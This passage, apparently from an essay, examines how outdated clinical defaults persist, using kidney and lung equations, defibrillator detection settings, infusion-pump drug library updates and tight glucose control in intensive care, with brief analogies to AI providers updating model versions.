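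*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pooled American studies, also reports that the old equations tend to overestimate filtration in Black people.

The two sides disagree about which patients should bear the equation's error. In the developers' tests, the average errors for Black patients and for others were 7.6 units apart under the 2009 equation with its race term deleted, and 7.5 apart under the 2021 equation. Refitting the equation left the gap almost unchanged and moved about half of the error from Black patients to everyone else. Any formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex will have an average error for at least one group, and collecting more data will not settle which group that should be.

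A different blood marker, cystatin C, might avoid this disagreement. It is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and it appears to relate to filtration in the same way whatever a patient's race. KDIGO recommends combining it with creatinine where laboratories can measure it, but it costs more than creatinine, and 71.5% of the laboratories in the European survey did not measure it.

Few people on either side of the American debate defend deleting the race term without a substitute. Titus quotes Neil Powe, who co-chaired the task force, as saying that change was necessary but "we needed a pathway to replacement".

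### An equation nobody defends

In the same European survey, 17.1% of laboratories still used MDRD, which no party to the dispute recommends. The Americans have replaced it, the Europeans prefer the 2009 equation or EKFC, and Williams argues for new race-specific equations.

The University Hospital of Rome Tor Vergata was still using the MDRD equation in 2026. Baldetti, Belardi and colleagues (2026), some of whom work in the hospital's laboratory, call MDRD outdated and note that the latest guidelines no longer mention it. To choose a successor, they ran four equations on the records of 1,438 patients in *Retrospective and comparative assessment of MDRD, CKD-EPI, and EKFC equations*. Switching from MDRD to the 2009 CKD-EPI equation would put 10.5% of the patients in a different disease stage, some milder and some more severe. Compared with the 2009 equation, EKFC would put 174 patients in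 a more severe stage, and the 2021 CKD-EPI equation would put 189 in a milder one. They favoured the 2009 equation.

Comparing the options before changing a hospital's results is sensible. But the dispute over the newer equations can't explain why the laboratory had kept MDRD until then, because the 2009 equation had been available for twelve years before the 2021 one existed. Some laboratories are even further behind. *Laboratory diagnostics of chronic kidney disease in Serbia* (Lukić, Mrdaković and Milinković, 2026) reports that more than a third of the 83 Serbian laboratories surveyed in 2025 did not calculate eGFR at all.

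### How a breath becomes "normal" or "impaired"

Experts have had a similar argument about lung testing. A patient blows as hard as possible into a spirometer, which records how much air comes out in the first second and in the whole breath. These volumes mean little until the software compares them with those of healthy people of the same age, sex and height.

The equations of the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) supply three numbers for that comparison: the healthy median (M), the spread around it (S) and a correction for skew (L). The software then calculates a score:

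z = ((measured volume / M)^L − 1) / (L × S)

A score below −1.645 places the patient in the lowest 5% of healthy people and is usually reported as abnormal. Suppose L is 1, S is 0.13 and a man blows out 3.0 litres. The same breath scores −1.28, which is normal, if the median is 3.6 litres, but −1.78, which is abnormal, if the median is 3.9 litres.

GLI 2012 has separate equations for white, Black, North-East Asian and South-East Asian people, and another for everyone else. The predicted median is lower for Black patients than for white patients, so the same breath looks healthier if the clinic records the patient as Black. GLI Global, published a decade later, uses the same measurements but weights the groups equally and leaves race out. Compared with GLI 2012, it generally makes Black patients' results look worse and white patients' results look better.

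In *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), the American Thoracic Society advised replacing the race-specific equations with race-neutral ones. It also warned of uncertain effects and possible harms, and called for a review of how doctors, employers and insurers use the results.

Diao, He and colleagues (2024) estimated those effects in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, using data on 369,077 people from American and British health studies and the US transplant network. They projected that a national switch to GLI Global could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. It could also change medical impairment ratings for 8.16 million people, eligibility for certain jobs for 2.28 million, and military disability compensation for 413,000. Diagnoses of breathing impairment without airway obstruction would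 rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them. The change could also bring both benefits and harms to the same group. A Black firefighter with a lower score might gain compensation or an earlier diagnosis, but he might also lose his job, and a surgeon might be less willing to remove a tumour from his lung. A clinic could reasonably want to review its cut-offs before changing the equation.

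Another clinic might use GLI 2012 only because the equation is built into its old spirometer, and its reports would look identical to the first clinic's.

### Telling a reason from a delay

Three questions help separate such cases. Does the user know that a recognized authority has withdrawn the default? Has the user given a reason for not following that advice? Does anyone with relevant expertise defend what the user is running instead?

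A European laboratory that knows of the American change and keeps the 2009 equation on its federation's advice passes all three questions. The Rome laboratory knew that MDRD was out of date and had a reason for choosing its successor carefully, but it fails the third question because nobody defends MDRD. An American laboratory that deleted the race term and believes the update is complete fails the first. The lung clinic that is reviewing its cut-offs passes if it has written down its reason, since some specialists still defend race-specific equations. The clinic with the old spirometer runs the same equation but fails because it has no reason of its own.

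The test identifies a judgement without showing that it is right, and a laboratory that has neglected the question for years can always find a respectable reason afterwards. The answers can also change while the software stays the same. In 2022, EFLM told laboratories to keep the 2009 equation until a considerably better one was available, but its committee now prefers EKFC. A laboratory that still cites the 2022 statement needs a newer reason to keep the 2009 equation, such as a shortage of specialists to see the extra patients.

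## Device settings: factory values, installed devices and late updates

A clinic with an old blood analyser can use an outdated kidney equation for years without anyone outside the clinic knowing. Implanted defibrillators are easier to track, because many send their settings to the manufacturer through a monitor in the patient's home. Researchers can therefore compare a device's settings at the time experts changed their advice with its settings several years later. Hospital infusion pumps keep similar logs.

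### When a defibrillator treats

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire running into the heart. Its main purpose is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood. Untreated fibrillation kills within minutes. The device also treats ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the same chambers. Tachycardia can cause collapse or turn into fibrillation, but it can also stop by itself after a few seconds.

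The device measures the gap between heartbeats in milliseconds. Dividing 60,000 by the gap gives the heart rate in beats per minute, so a gap of 300 milliseconds means a rate of 200. The detection rate is the heart rate at which the device starts to count a rhythm as dangerous. The delay is how long the rhythm must last before treatment begins. Treatment is either a burst of rapid pacing or a shock.

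With a low detection rate and a short delay, a defibrillator will catch almost every dangerous rhythm, but it will also treat rhythms that would have stopped anyway or that did not come from the lower chambers. Doctors long accepted the extra treatment as necessary for safety. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of wearable defibrillators, describes how a series of trials undermined that view. In one of the first, PREPARE, 9% of patients on less aggressive settings had a shock in their first year, compared with 17% of patients on the usual ones.

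MADIT-RIT, published in November 2012, was the first large randomised trial to show that a defibrillator's settings affect whether patients live or die. It compared three programmes:

| Programme | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | treat after 2.5 seconds | treat after 1 second | treat after 1 second |
| High-rate | do not treat | treat after 2.5 seconds | treat after 2.5 seconds |
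| Delayed | treat after 60 seconds | treat after 12 seconds | treat after 2.5 seconds |

Suppose a patient's heart races at 180 beats per minute for 20 seconds and then settles. The conventional programme would treat this after 2.5 seconds. The high-rate programme would never treat it, and the delayed programme would wait a minute, by which time the episode would be over.

Both newer programmes reduced inappropriate treatment, and fewer patients died in the high-rate group than in the conventional group. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), patients also received fewer treatments for genuine ventricular tachycardia without being harmed more, which suggests that many of the slower episodes end on their own. The college nonetheless called the results hypothesis-generating. The investigators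 also warned that there were few deaths, according to Cardiovascular Business' conference report, *AHA*.

Later evidence supports the reduction in shocks better than the reduction in deaths. *Predictors of Shock-Reduction Programming and Its Impact on Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapies* (Beyer, Harrell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 6,781 US patients with Biotronik devices, half of whom had shock-reducing settings. Those patients had 5.1 shocks per 100 patient-years, compared with 7.2 for the others, but overall mortality was about the same. Only patients without coronary disease seemed to live longer with the shock-reducing settings. Doctors chose the settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

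### What doctors did after the trial

Varma, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *How Well Do Results From Randomized Clinical Trials and/or Recommendations*, used the remote monitoring records of 232,982 US patients to see whether doctors adopted the trial's settings. The patients had all received Boston Scientific devices between 2008 and 2017, about half of them before the trial was published.

The share of newly implanted devices with either of the trial's two newer programmes rose from 0.5% before publication to 13.6% afterwards. The paper describes 13.6% as the figure for the following year, but its denominator is all 116,129 patients who received a device after the trial. In either case, use of the trial settings rose quickly at first, then grew by less than six percentage points over the next few years and was still below 20% five years after publication.

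Doctors used the high-rate programme in 10.6% of new implants and the delayed one in 3%, although the two had performed similarly in the trial. Convenience may partly explain the difference. The trial's investigators had described the high-rate programme as simple to set up and the delayed one as complex.

Adoption was much higher when measured against a looser standard. In November 2015, a consensus statement from four heart-rhythm societies recommended a detection rate of at least 185 beats per minute, a delay of at least 6 seconds, or both. About 40% of new devices already met this standard in 2012, before the trial came out. The share rose to 57.4% in 2013, 70.8% in 2015 and 73.2% in the year after the consensus statement.

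So the trial changed practice considerably, even though most doctors did not copy its settings. The consensus statement added almost nothing to that change, partly because it recommended what most doctors were already doing. But more than a quarter of new devices still did not meet its recommendations a year later, so there were still many doctors to persuade.

The results were far worse for patients who already had a device. Varma and colleagues identified 91,171 people who had received one before the trial and whose devices were still sending data after it. Of these, 58,739 had their device reprogrammed at one or more appointments after publication. Only 1,165 of those devices, or 2.0%, ended up with the trial settings, compared with 1.3% at the outset. The consensus statement did somewhat better, with 8.5% of the older devices that doctors reprogrammed after it appeared getting the settings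 it recommended.

These patients were in the clinic and staff were changing some of their device settings, so lack of access does not explain why old detection rates were left in place. The records do not include the reasons for each decision, but Varma and colleagues suggest that preventing future shocks is a low priority when a patient hasn't had any treatment from the device. A doctor who implants a new device has to choose a detection rate that day, even if only by accepting the factory value. At a follow-up visit for some other problem, the old rate stays unless somebody raises the subject.

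Giving centres feedback and offering training seems to help. Varma and colleagues describe an earlier, smaller study in which only 19% of patients had a delayed setting for fibrillation. The researchers sent each centre a report on how its own patients' devices were programmed and offered training. Use of the recommended settings improved by 20%, including among patients who received their devices before the evidence came out, and the risk of a shock fell by 25%.

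Boston Scientific funded the study behind the national figures and employed three of its five authors. The data cover only the company's devices and only patients with remote monitoring, who tend to receive better care, so adoption among other patients may have been lower still.

### What happened when the factory setting changed

Varma and colleagues thought manufacturers could help by changing their factory settings, but pointed out that this would reach only new implants. A defibrillator can stay in use for more than ten years, so a factory setting may remain in place while the advice changes several times.

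Boston Scientific changed its factory settings in June 2020 to make high-rate programming easier to adopt. *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery* (Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, 2026) reports what followed in 4,021 patients at 27 Italian centres. The company's devices can divide fast rhythms into three zones, from slowest to fastest: VT-1, VT and VF. When a zone is in monitor mode, the device records rhythms in that zone but does not treat them.

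| Settings at the first clinic check | Before 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| VT-1 zone in monitor mode | 18% | 88% |
| VF zone above 200 beats per minute, with a delay over 2.5 seconds | 22% | 61% |
| VT zone in monitor mode | 19% | 23% |
| All high-rate criteria met | 0.3% | 15% |

The change in the first row is very large for this field. No trial or guideline in the American data changed practice by 70 percentage points. But a device meets all the criteria only if it has every setting, so full compliance cannot be more common than the least common setting. Most doctors continued to let the device treat rhythms in the VT zone, so full compliance could be at most 23%.

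Some of them probably had good reasons. About 15% of Italian implants go to people who have already survived a dangerous arrhythmia, and a doctor may want the device to treat such a patient at lower heart rates. Perrotta and colleagues did not know which patients these were.

Settings on devices already in patients hardly changed. At the first clinic check, 179 of the 4,021 devices met all the high-rate criteria, and 183 did at the last transmission, typically about three years after implantation. The paper gives this as a rise from 4% to 5%, but most of that difference comes from rounding 4.45% and 4.55%.

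The study had no control group, so we can't be sure the factory change caused the shift in new implants. The rhythm societies had published detailed advice for each manufacturer's devices only a year earlier, in 2019, which may also have contributed. The "before" figures also pool more than a decade of implants, which could hide an improvement already under way by 2019. A comparison with another manufacturer's devices in the same hospitals would have helped. Two authors work for Boston Scientific, which has an interest in showing that its new settings made a difference.

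Still, the VT zone offers a rough comparison, because that setting barely changed even though the same doctors had the same advice in the same years. The settings that changed most followed the manufacturer's new values. The 2019 advice alone seems unlikely to have produced this pattern.

Compliance is also low across manufacturers. *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, by Saleh, Arnold and colleagues, examined 1,815 European patients with heart failure who had received a defibrillator as a precaution between 2018 and 2022. Of the devices, 68.7% did not have the restrictive settings that guidelines recommend, and about a third could treat a rhythm of 180 beats per minute or less.

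An AI provider would probably see a similar pattern if it made a better model the default for new customers and left existing customers on their pinned versions. New customers would mostly get the better model, and many existing customers would stay on the old one. The comparison fails once the provider retires the old version, because its servers then stop answering requests for it, whereas Boston Scientific cannot withdraw a detection rate already set in an implanted device.

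### Patients whose devices did not treat them in time

A high detection rate is dangerous because the device may not respond to a rhythm that kills the patient. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) reports ten cases collected from four institutions between April 2015 and January 2017. All ten patients had a normally functioning defibrillator that failed to treat fibrillation or treated it late. Five died of untreated fibrillation, four needed an external defibrillator, and a late shock from the implanted device saved one.

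In seven of the ten, the detection rate was within the range that the consensus statement recommended, but no published trial had tested it on that manufacturer's devices. Each trial had used devices from a single manufacturer. The consensus statement turned their results into general advice, which assumed that a detection rate of 200 would work in much the same way in any device.

A 62-year-old man had a Medtronic device with a detection rate of 200 beats per minute. His tachycardia ran mostly at about 188 to 200, just too slow for the device to treat, and then turned into fibrillation. The device would have detected the tachycardia at a setting of 182, which trials had tested on Medtronic devices.

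A 66-year-old man's St. Jude Medical device detected fibrillation and began charging for a shock. But the electrical signals in fibrillation are small and irregular, and the device missed some of them. The software then classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage. According to Thøgersen and colleagues, the device would have delivered the shock if its detection rate had been set to 180, the value tested in a trial. It was set to 190, which was within the range the consensus statement recommended.

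An 87-year-old man's device had a much lower tachycardia threshold, 150 beats per minute, but that didn't save him either. In the tachycardia zone, Medtronic devices count only consecutive fast beats. Whenever his device missed a signal, it treated the gap as a slow beat and reset the count to zero.

The cases of these ten patients show how the failures happened but not how common they are, and they leave out anyone who avoided a harmful shock because of the same settings. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020), which revised the advice for each manufacturer, acknowledged that patients had come to harm under the recommended settings. It argued that large trials and registries should still count for more than individual cases, because a failure to treat leaves a detailed record, while a patient who is spared an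 unnecessary shock never finds out.

A London hospital began using the same general settings for every manufacturer's devices in 2013. Partly in response to the ten cases, Khan, Jahagirdar and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of generic ICD programming on clinical outcomes*, compared its patients before and after that change. Among 583 patients who had never had a dangerous arrhythmia, 91.5% of those on the new settings received no treatment from the device, compared with 73.6% of those on the old ones. Fainting and death did not increase significantly. Among the 420 patients who had had a dangerous arrhythmia, the reduction in treatments was not statistically significant, but again there was no increase in harm.

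This is reassuring about common harms, but a study of 1,003 patients could easily miss a rare one. For example, Barts, another London hospital, checked 849 patients on a similar programme in 2020 and found no undetected arrhythmias over an average of 20 months, according to *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review by its staff and others. It therefore kept using these settings in a clinic of more than 4,000 patients. Staff later found six patients who had died unexpectedly without receiving the shocks they needed.

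The two findings are compatible. When a study of n patients finds no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, using the usual 95% confidence limit. For 849 patients that is 0.35%, or up to 14 people in a clinic of 4,000 over a similar period.

The real number is hard to know because hospitals rarely check a defibrillator after its owner dies. According to the review, reports to the FDA of untreated arrhythmias rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023. The higher detection rates could explain the rise, but so could greater willingness to report.

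This makes the compliance figures harder to interpret. A cardiologist who keeps a Medtronic device at 182 because trials tested that value has a reason an expert would recognise, and that reason may explain some of the 68.7% in the European study. It is a weaker excuse in the American and Italian studies, which covered only Boston Scientific devices, because MADIT-RIT had tested its settings on that company's devices. The seven cases also show why copying a number is not enough when the software around it differs. The same problem arises when an AI provider replaces the model behind a customer's existing prompts.

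### The drug library in an infusion pump

Nobody argues for keeping an old drug library in an infusion pump, so disagreement doesn't explain slow updates here. The pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. Its drug library lists the drugs the hospital uses and the dose limits for each. A nurse picks the drug and enters the dose, and the pump alerts the nurse if the dose is outside the limits.

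Hospital pharmacists revise these limits regularly. Suppose they lower the maximum for a drug from 20 units an hour to 10, and a nurse enters 15 by mistake. A pump with the new library gives an alert, but one with the old library starts the infusion. If the pharmacists had raised the limit from 10 to 20, a pump with the old library would give a false alert at 15. False alerts can also do harm, because nurses learn to dismiss warnings.

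On the widely used BD Alaris pumps, an update takes two steps. The hospital's server sends the new library over the wireless network, and a pump that is switched on and connected can download it. The pump then stores the new library in its memory but keeps working normally with the old limits until somebody restarts it, which installs the new ones.

Few of the people who use the pumps know this. *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates* (2019) surveyed 778 staff, nine-tenths of them nurses, at five Indiana health systems in 2017. Fewer than 10% could identify the steps in an update, only 18% knew that a pump that is switched on may not have the latest library, and 36% were unsure whether their hospital routinely updated its libraries. Yet 53% considered the update process effective. The researchers attributed much of the confusion to the pumps, which make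 it hard to find the current version or see that an update is waiting.

*Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update* (Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues, 2019) examined 25 library releases at three hospitals in 2015 and 2016. After a release, updating half of the pumps took at least 6 days, and updating 80% took at least 15. The hospitals issued a new library every 28.8 days on average, so for much of each month they had two or more versions in use.

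At each of the three hospitals, nurses programmed at least 16% of infusions on pumps with an outdated library. Hsu and colleagues put the resulting share of false alerts at 18%, 24.4% and 27%. They also found two cases in which an old library failed to give an alert for a high-risk drug. One involved the anaesthetic propofol and the other potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose.

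### Why the last pumps take so long

The simplest way to model these updates is to assume that every outdated pump has the same chance of updating on any given day. If S(t) is the share of pumps still outdated t days after a release, then:

S(t) = exp(−kt)

Here k is the daily rate of updating. If half of the pumps have updated by day 6, then exp(−6k) = 0.5, so k = 0.693/6, or about 0.1155 per day. By day 15, the share still outdated should be exp(−15 × 0.1155), or 18%, so 82% should have updated. The hospitals reached 80% at about that point or later, so the model fits the first two weeks well.

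Smart pumps can keep using an old drug library long after the hospital replaces it. In *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays*, DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan (2018) studied 49 hospitals in 12 health systems. They measured each delay from the day the hospital replaced a library to the last alert from the old version. Eleven of the 12 systems had delays, with medians from 22 to 192 days. The longest delay was 661 days.

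A single forgotten pump can cause a delay like that, so we can infer little about a typical pump from these figures. But the model cannot account for even one such pump. Under the model, fewer than one pump in a fleet of 3,500 would still be outdated after 71 days, and the chance of finding any after 661 days is effectively zero.

It is wrong to assume that all pumps are equally likely to update. Suppose instead that 95% of them update with a half-life of 5.6 days and the other 5% with a half-life of 200 days. The 5% and the 200 days are invented for illustration, but they give a much more realistic result. This table shows how many of the 3,500 pumps would still be outdated under each assumption.

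| Days after release | All pumps update at the same rate | 5% of pumps are much slower |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| 15 | 619 | 683 |
| 71 | 1 | 137 |
| 192 | 0 | 90 |
| 661 | 0 | 18 |

The two versions are hard to tell apart in the first two weeks, when most hospitals would be watching. Pumps that are easy to update get updated first, so those still outdated are increasingly the difficult ones. A manager who sees 80% of pumps updated after 15 days and expects the rest to follow at the same pace will underestimate how long the remaining pumps, which matter most, will take.

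A pump could end up in the slow group for several reasons. It cannot download anything while it is switched off in a storeroom, so when a ward runs short and somebody fetches it, the first patient may get an infusion under limits that are months old. A pump that has moved to another site may be out of reach of the hospital's network. One that runs for weeks without a restart may have the new library in its memory all that time without installing it.

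The longest recorded delay, 661 days, may also be an underestimate. A pump appears in these data only when its old library produces an alert, so an outdated pump that stays in a cupboard or delivers only ordinary doses is not counted. The study covered two years, so it could not have found a much longer delay.

But counting pumps can exaggerate how many patients an old library affects. Under the constant-rate model, an average of 29% of pumps are outdated over the 28.8 days between releases. If the reported minimum describes one of the three hospitals, only about 16% of infusions there used an old library. Differences in pump use would explain such a gap, because nurses restart busy pumps more often and those pumps deliver more of the infusions.

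Copies of an AI model that customers have downloaded to their own machines are the equivalent of the pump in the storeroom. A model that runs only on its developer's servers has no such copies. A developer that monitors an update for only the first few weeks could make the same mistake as the hospital manager.

### A hospital system that looks for its pumps

Updates can go much faster. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe Parkview Health, a system of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest with 3,500 large infusion pumps. Typically, 75% of the pumps have the new library within 72 hours. That is a half-life of 1.5 days, compared with 6 days or more at the hospitals Hsu and colleagues studied.

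Parkview uses another manufacturer's pumps, so some of the difference may come from the equipment. Two of the three authors also work there, and "typically" is not a measured distribution. But several of the hospitals' practices should help. All 11 share one drug list, so there is only one library to maintain. An automated report shows which pumps have not updated. A nurse whose main job is pump safety follows the reports and works with the pharmacists on the settings.

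Staff also search for the missing pumps, which turn up in storage units, on ambulances and at other sites. The search is necessary even with a half-life of 1.5 days, because not every pump updates at that rate. If they all did, fewer than one of the 3,500 would be outdated after 18 days.

A wrong dose limit would also reach three-quarters of the pumps within 72 hours, so Parkview first installs each library on a separate training system. It has also used monitoring to catch a fault that testing missed. Staff noticed that pumps had stopped filling in the infusion rate automatically, but the first inquiries dismissed recent upgrades to other hospital software as the cause. The pump data then showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months, and the upgrades were found to have caused them.

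Parkview releases a new library every two months, about half as often as the hospitals in the earlier study. Each release makes every pump outdated until that pump updates, so fewer releases mean less time with mixed versions. Under the constant-rate model, a half-life of 1.5 days and a release every 60 days would leave under 4% of pumps outdated at any given time, compared with 29% at the other hospitals. However, a routine correction may wait up to two months for the next release, although Parkview issued libraries more often during the COVID-19 pandemic.

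## Treatment rules kept alive by protocols, targets and retracted studies

In intensive care, a patient's insulin dose usually comes from a protocol, a written table that gives a new infusion rate for each blood-sugar reading. The infusion pump can alert a nurse to a dangerous dose, but it doesn't work out how much insulin the patient needs. A hospital can rewrite a protocol without waiting for a manufacturer or a wireless network, so protocols could change quickly once a large trial shows that more patients die under them.

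### Two trials of tight control

Severe illness raises blood sugar, even in people who have never had diabetes, and patients with high readings are more likely to die. In 2001 researchers in Leuven, Belgium, published a trial of what became known as tight control. They gave half of their 1,548 surgical patients enough insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL, roughly the normal range. The other half got insulin only if their blood sugar rose above 215. Under tight control, 4.6% of patients died in intensive care, compared with 8.0% under the usual treatment.

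According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations then pushed hard for early adoption in both medical and surgical units. Bob Wachter, a hospital physician in San Francisco, later listed reasons for caution in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009). The evidence came from a single hospital, where two-thirds of the patients were recovering from heart or chest surgery. Each nurse there looked after one patient, while most American units had one nurse for every two patients. The Leuven group could not repeat the result in its own medical patients.

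The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial found the opposite. In *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) randomised 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals to a blood sugar target of either 81 to 108 mg/dL or 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, a difference of about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. Blood sugar fell to 40 or below, low enough to injure the brain, in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the others.

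Two American societies for diabetes and hormone specialists changed their blood sugar target for intensive care in 2009, according to *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a Brazilian position statement. So by the end of that year, tight blood sugar control had been withdrawn as the default.

### What American units did

Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, followed 353,464 admissions to 113 US intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend line to the data and tests whether it breaks on the day a trial appears. With a single trial, published at time T, the simplest version is:

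share(t) = a + b × t + A × (c + d × (t − T))

A is 0 before publication and 1 afterwards. The number c is the sudden jump at publication, and d is the change in slope. If doctors had abandoned tight control after NICE-SUGAR, c or d would be clearly negative.

Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. The share then rose by a relative 1.7% per quarter, which would take it to 17.5% after the first quarter. By 2009 it had reached about 23%, according to The Incidental Economist's *It's hard for doctors to unlearn things*. It did not fall after NICE-SUGAR. The only quick response was an immediate 22.4% relative drop in the share of patients with a reading below 70, which then stayed level.

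Niven and colleagues conclude that there was little or no de-adoption, but their measure is crude. They classified each patient by the most extreme blood sugar reading on the first day. If a woman arrives with a reading of 240 and the nurses bring it down to 100 by evening, she counts as having high blood sugar, even though her unit followed a tight protocol perfectly. A man who stays at 98 all day without insulin counts as tightly controlled, even in a unit that has never had such a protocol.

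The 17.2% at the start must consist largely of patients like him, since the Leuven trial had not yet appeared. The trial therefore seems to have changed the classification of only about six patients per hundred, and a complete reversal would have taken the share from 23% back to 17%. With so many admissions, a fall of that size would have been easy to detect, so the finding that practice did not revert is probably sound. The data are much weaker evidence of how many units still had a tight protocol.

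Even when a unit aims for tight control, its patients often miss the target range. In NICE-SUGAR, the tight-control group's blood sugar averaged 115, above the target's upper limit of 108. Individual patients' averages had a standard deviation of 18, so if they followed a bell curve, only about 35% of patients would have averaged 108 or less.

The drop in low readings could mean that nurses became more careful while still aiming for the old range, or that some units raised their targets slightly. Either change would have made patients safer without changing the headline figure much.

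### What happened in other countries

*Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) combines blood sugar readings from seven Dutch intensive care units, taken between September 2008 and July 2014, with the dates those units gave for changes to their written rules. Average blood sugar rose, and fewer readings were normal or low. Some changes in the readings followed the publication of the NICE-SUGAR trial and others followed a new international guideline in 2012, but changes were more frequent after a unit revised its own guideline. A few seemed unrelated to any rule. Seven units are too few to say much about a country, but the pattern fits the idea that local protocols affect practice more than journal articles do.

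Intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand had almost no tight glucose control to abandon. In *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR trial*, Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013) studied 176,505 patients in 49 units during the two years before the trial and the two years after it. They averaged each patient's highest and lowest first-day glucose readings, which earlier work had found to be very close to the average for the whole stay. They presumed that a unit practised tight control if its median patient was below 116 mg/dL. No unit met that standard in either period, and the overall average went from 143 to 145 mg/dL.

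These units had been ignoring the earlier advice, and their ordinary care already matched the safer arm of the trial when the evidence turned against that advice. However, the data begin in 2007, so some units may have adopted tight control after 2001 and dropped it before then.

Readings of 70 or below also became 14% less common in these hospitals. Giving up tight control can't have caused this, since none of them practised it. This makes the American drop of 22.4% a little harder to attribute to NICE-SUGAR, although that drop was immediate and the Australasian figure compares two-year averages.

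Units' reports of their own practice were unreliable. Kaukonen and colleagues cite a German study in which 65% of units believed they kept tight control in patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but only 6% of the patients were in the target range. A survey taken after 2009 could just as easily have recorded that units had abandoned tight control when they had not.

### A third trial

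Some doctors thought that NICE-SUGAR was evidence against a clumsy way of giving insulin, not against the target itself. A reader who signed as Charles commented under Wachter's post in January 2010 that their unit aimed for 90 to 130 with a computerised system and had low readings in fewer than 1% of patients. The reader asked why a trial with a rate of 6% or 7% should apply there.

That was a reasonable question, and it took until 2023 to answer. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues, 2023) reported a trial called TGC-Fast, in which a computer algorithm guided insulin dosing. The researchers, including Greet Van den Berghe, who had led the Leuven trial, withheld intravenous feeding for the first week in both groups because differences in early feeding might have explained why the previous trials disagreed.

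| Trial | Patients | Comparison group got insulin above | Deaths, tight control | Deaths, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2001 | 1,548 | 215 mg/dL | 4.6% in intensive care | 8.0% in intensive care |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 6,104 | 180 mg/dL | 27.5% within 90 days | 24.9% within 90 days |
| TGC-Fast, 2023 | 9,230 | 215 mg/dL | 10.5% within 90 days | 10.1% within 90 days |

Tight control produced no gain in survival in TGC-Fast, where the difference in deaths was well within chance. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 1.0% of the tight-control group and 0.7% of the others, so the algorithm had removed most of the danger of tight control. Severe kidney injury seemed less common under tight control.

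The target is still not entirely settled. Jacobi, Honarmand and Bircher (2024), in *Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults*, describe experts as evenly balanced over the right level, while *SCCM guidelines on glycaemic control for critically ill children and adults 2024* summarises current advice as moderate or conventional control. A unit with a good algorithm can therefore defend a low target today, but a unit that used a paper table and had frequent severe hypoglycaemia could not in 2011.

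### Protocols and order sets

Tight blood-sugar control entered hospitals as a procedure. In *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit*, Alm-Kruse, Bull and Laake (2008) describe how an 11-bed unit in Oslo introduced an algorithm for nurses to run, with a target of about 80 to 110 mg/dL, and trained doctors and nurses to use it. Blood-sugar control improved, but costs and the risk of low readings rose, and they concluded that the algorithm needed revising.

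Once a procedure like this is in place, tight control continues without anyone having to choose it again. A doctor admitting a patient signs an order set, a prepared list of the usual instructions, which may include the insulin protocol. The nurse then follows the table. A doctor who has read NICE-SUGAR and wants a different target has to notice that line, strike it out and write a new one for every patient. Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donation experiment showed how strongly a preselected answer affects people even when they can change it with one click. Changing the insulin order takes more work, and the nurse who carries it out can't alter it.

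The Dutch results are the best evidence for this explanation, because practice tended to change when the local guideline did. They don't prove it, since a unit that rewrites its guideline has probably already changed its mind, and its doctors might have treated patients differently even without the new one.

In the NICE-SUGAR trial, staff at all 42 hospitals took their instructions from algorithms on one secure website, so the organisers could in principle have changed the treatment everywhere by editing the algorithms. Ordinary hospitals each had their own copy of the rule. An AI developer that hosts its own model can likewise change it for every customer, but it can't edit the instructions that customers have written around the model, which are more like the hospital protocols.

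### Targets that reward the old rule

Wachter blamed quality measures, the scores that insurers and regulators use to judge hospitals. He wrote that national organisations had taken a single positive trial and built tight control into "bundles", sets of steps that a hospital must carry out together. He named the Surviving Sepsis Campaign and the Surgical Care Improvement Project. He argued that scores and payments had removed the traditional delay of five to 15 years before doctors adopted a new practice. In his view, the delay had one advantage, since it gave later studies time to expose a mistake.

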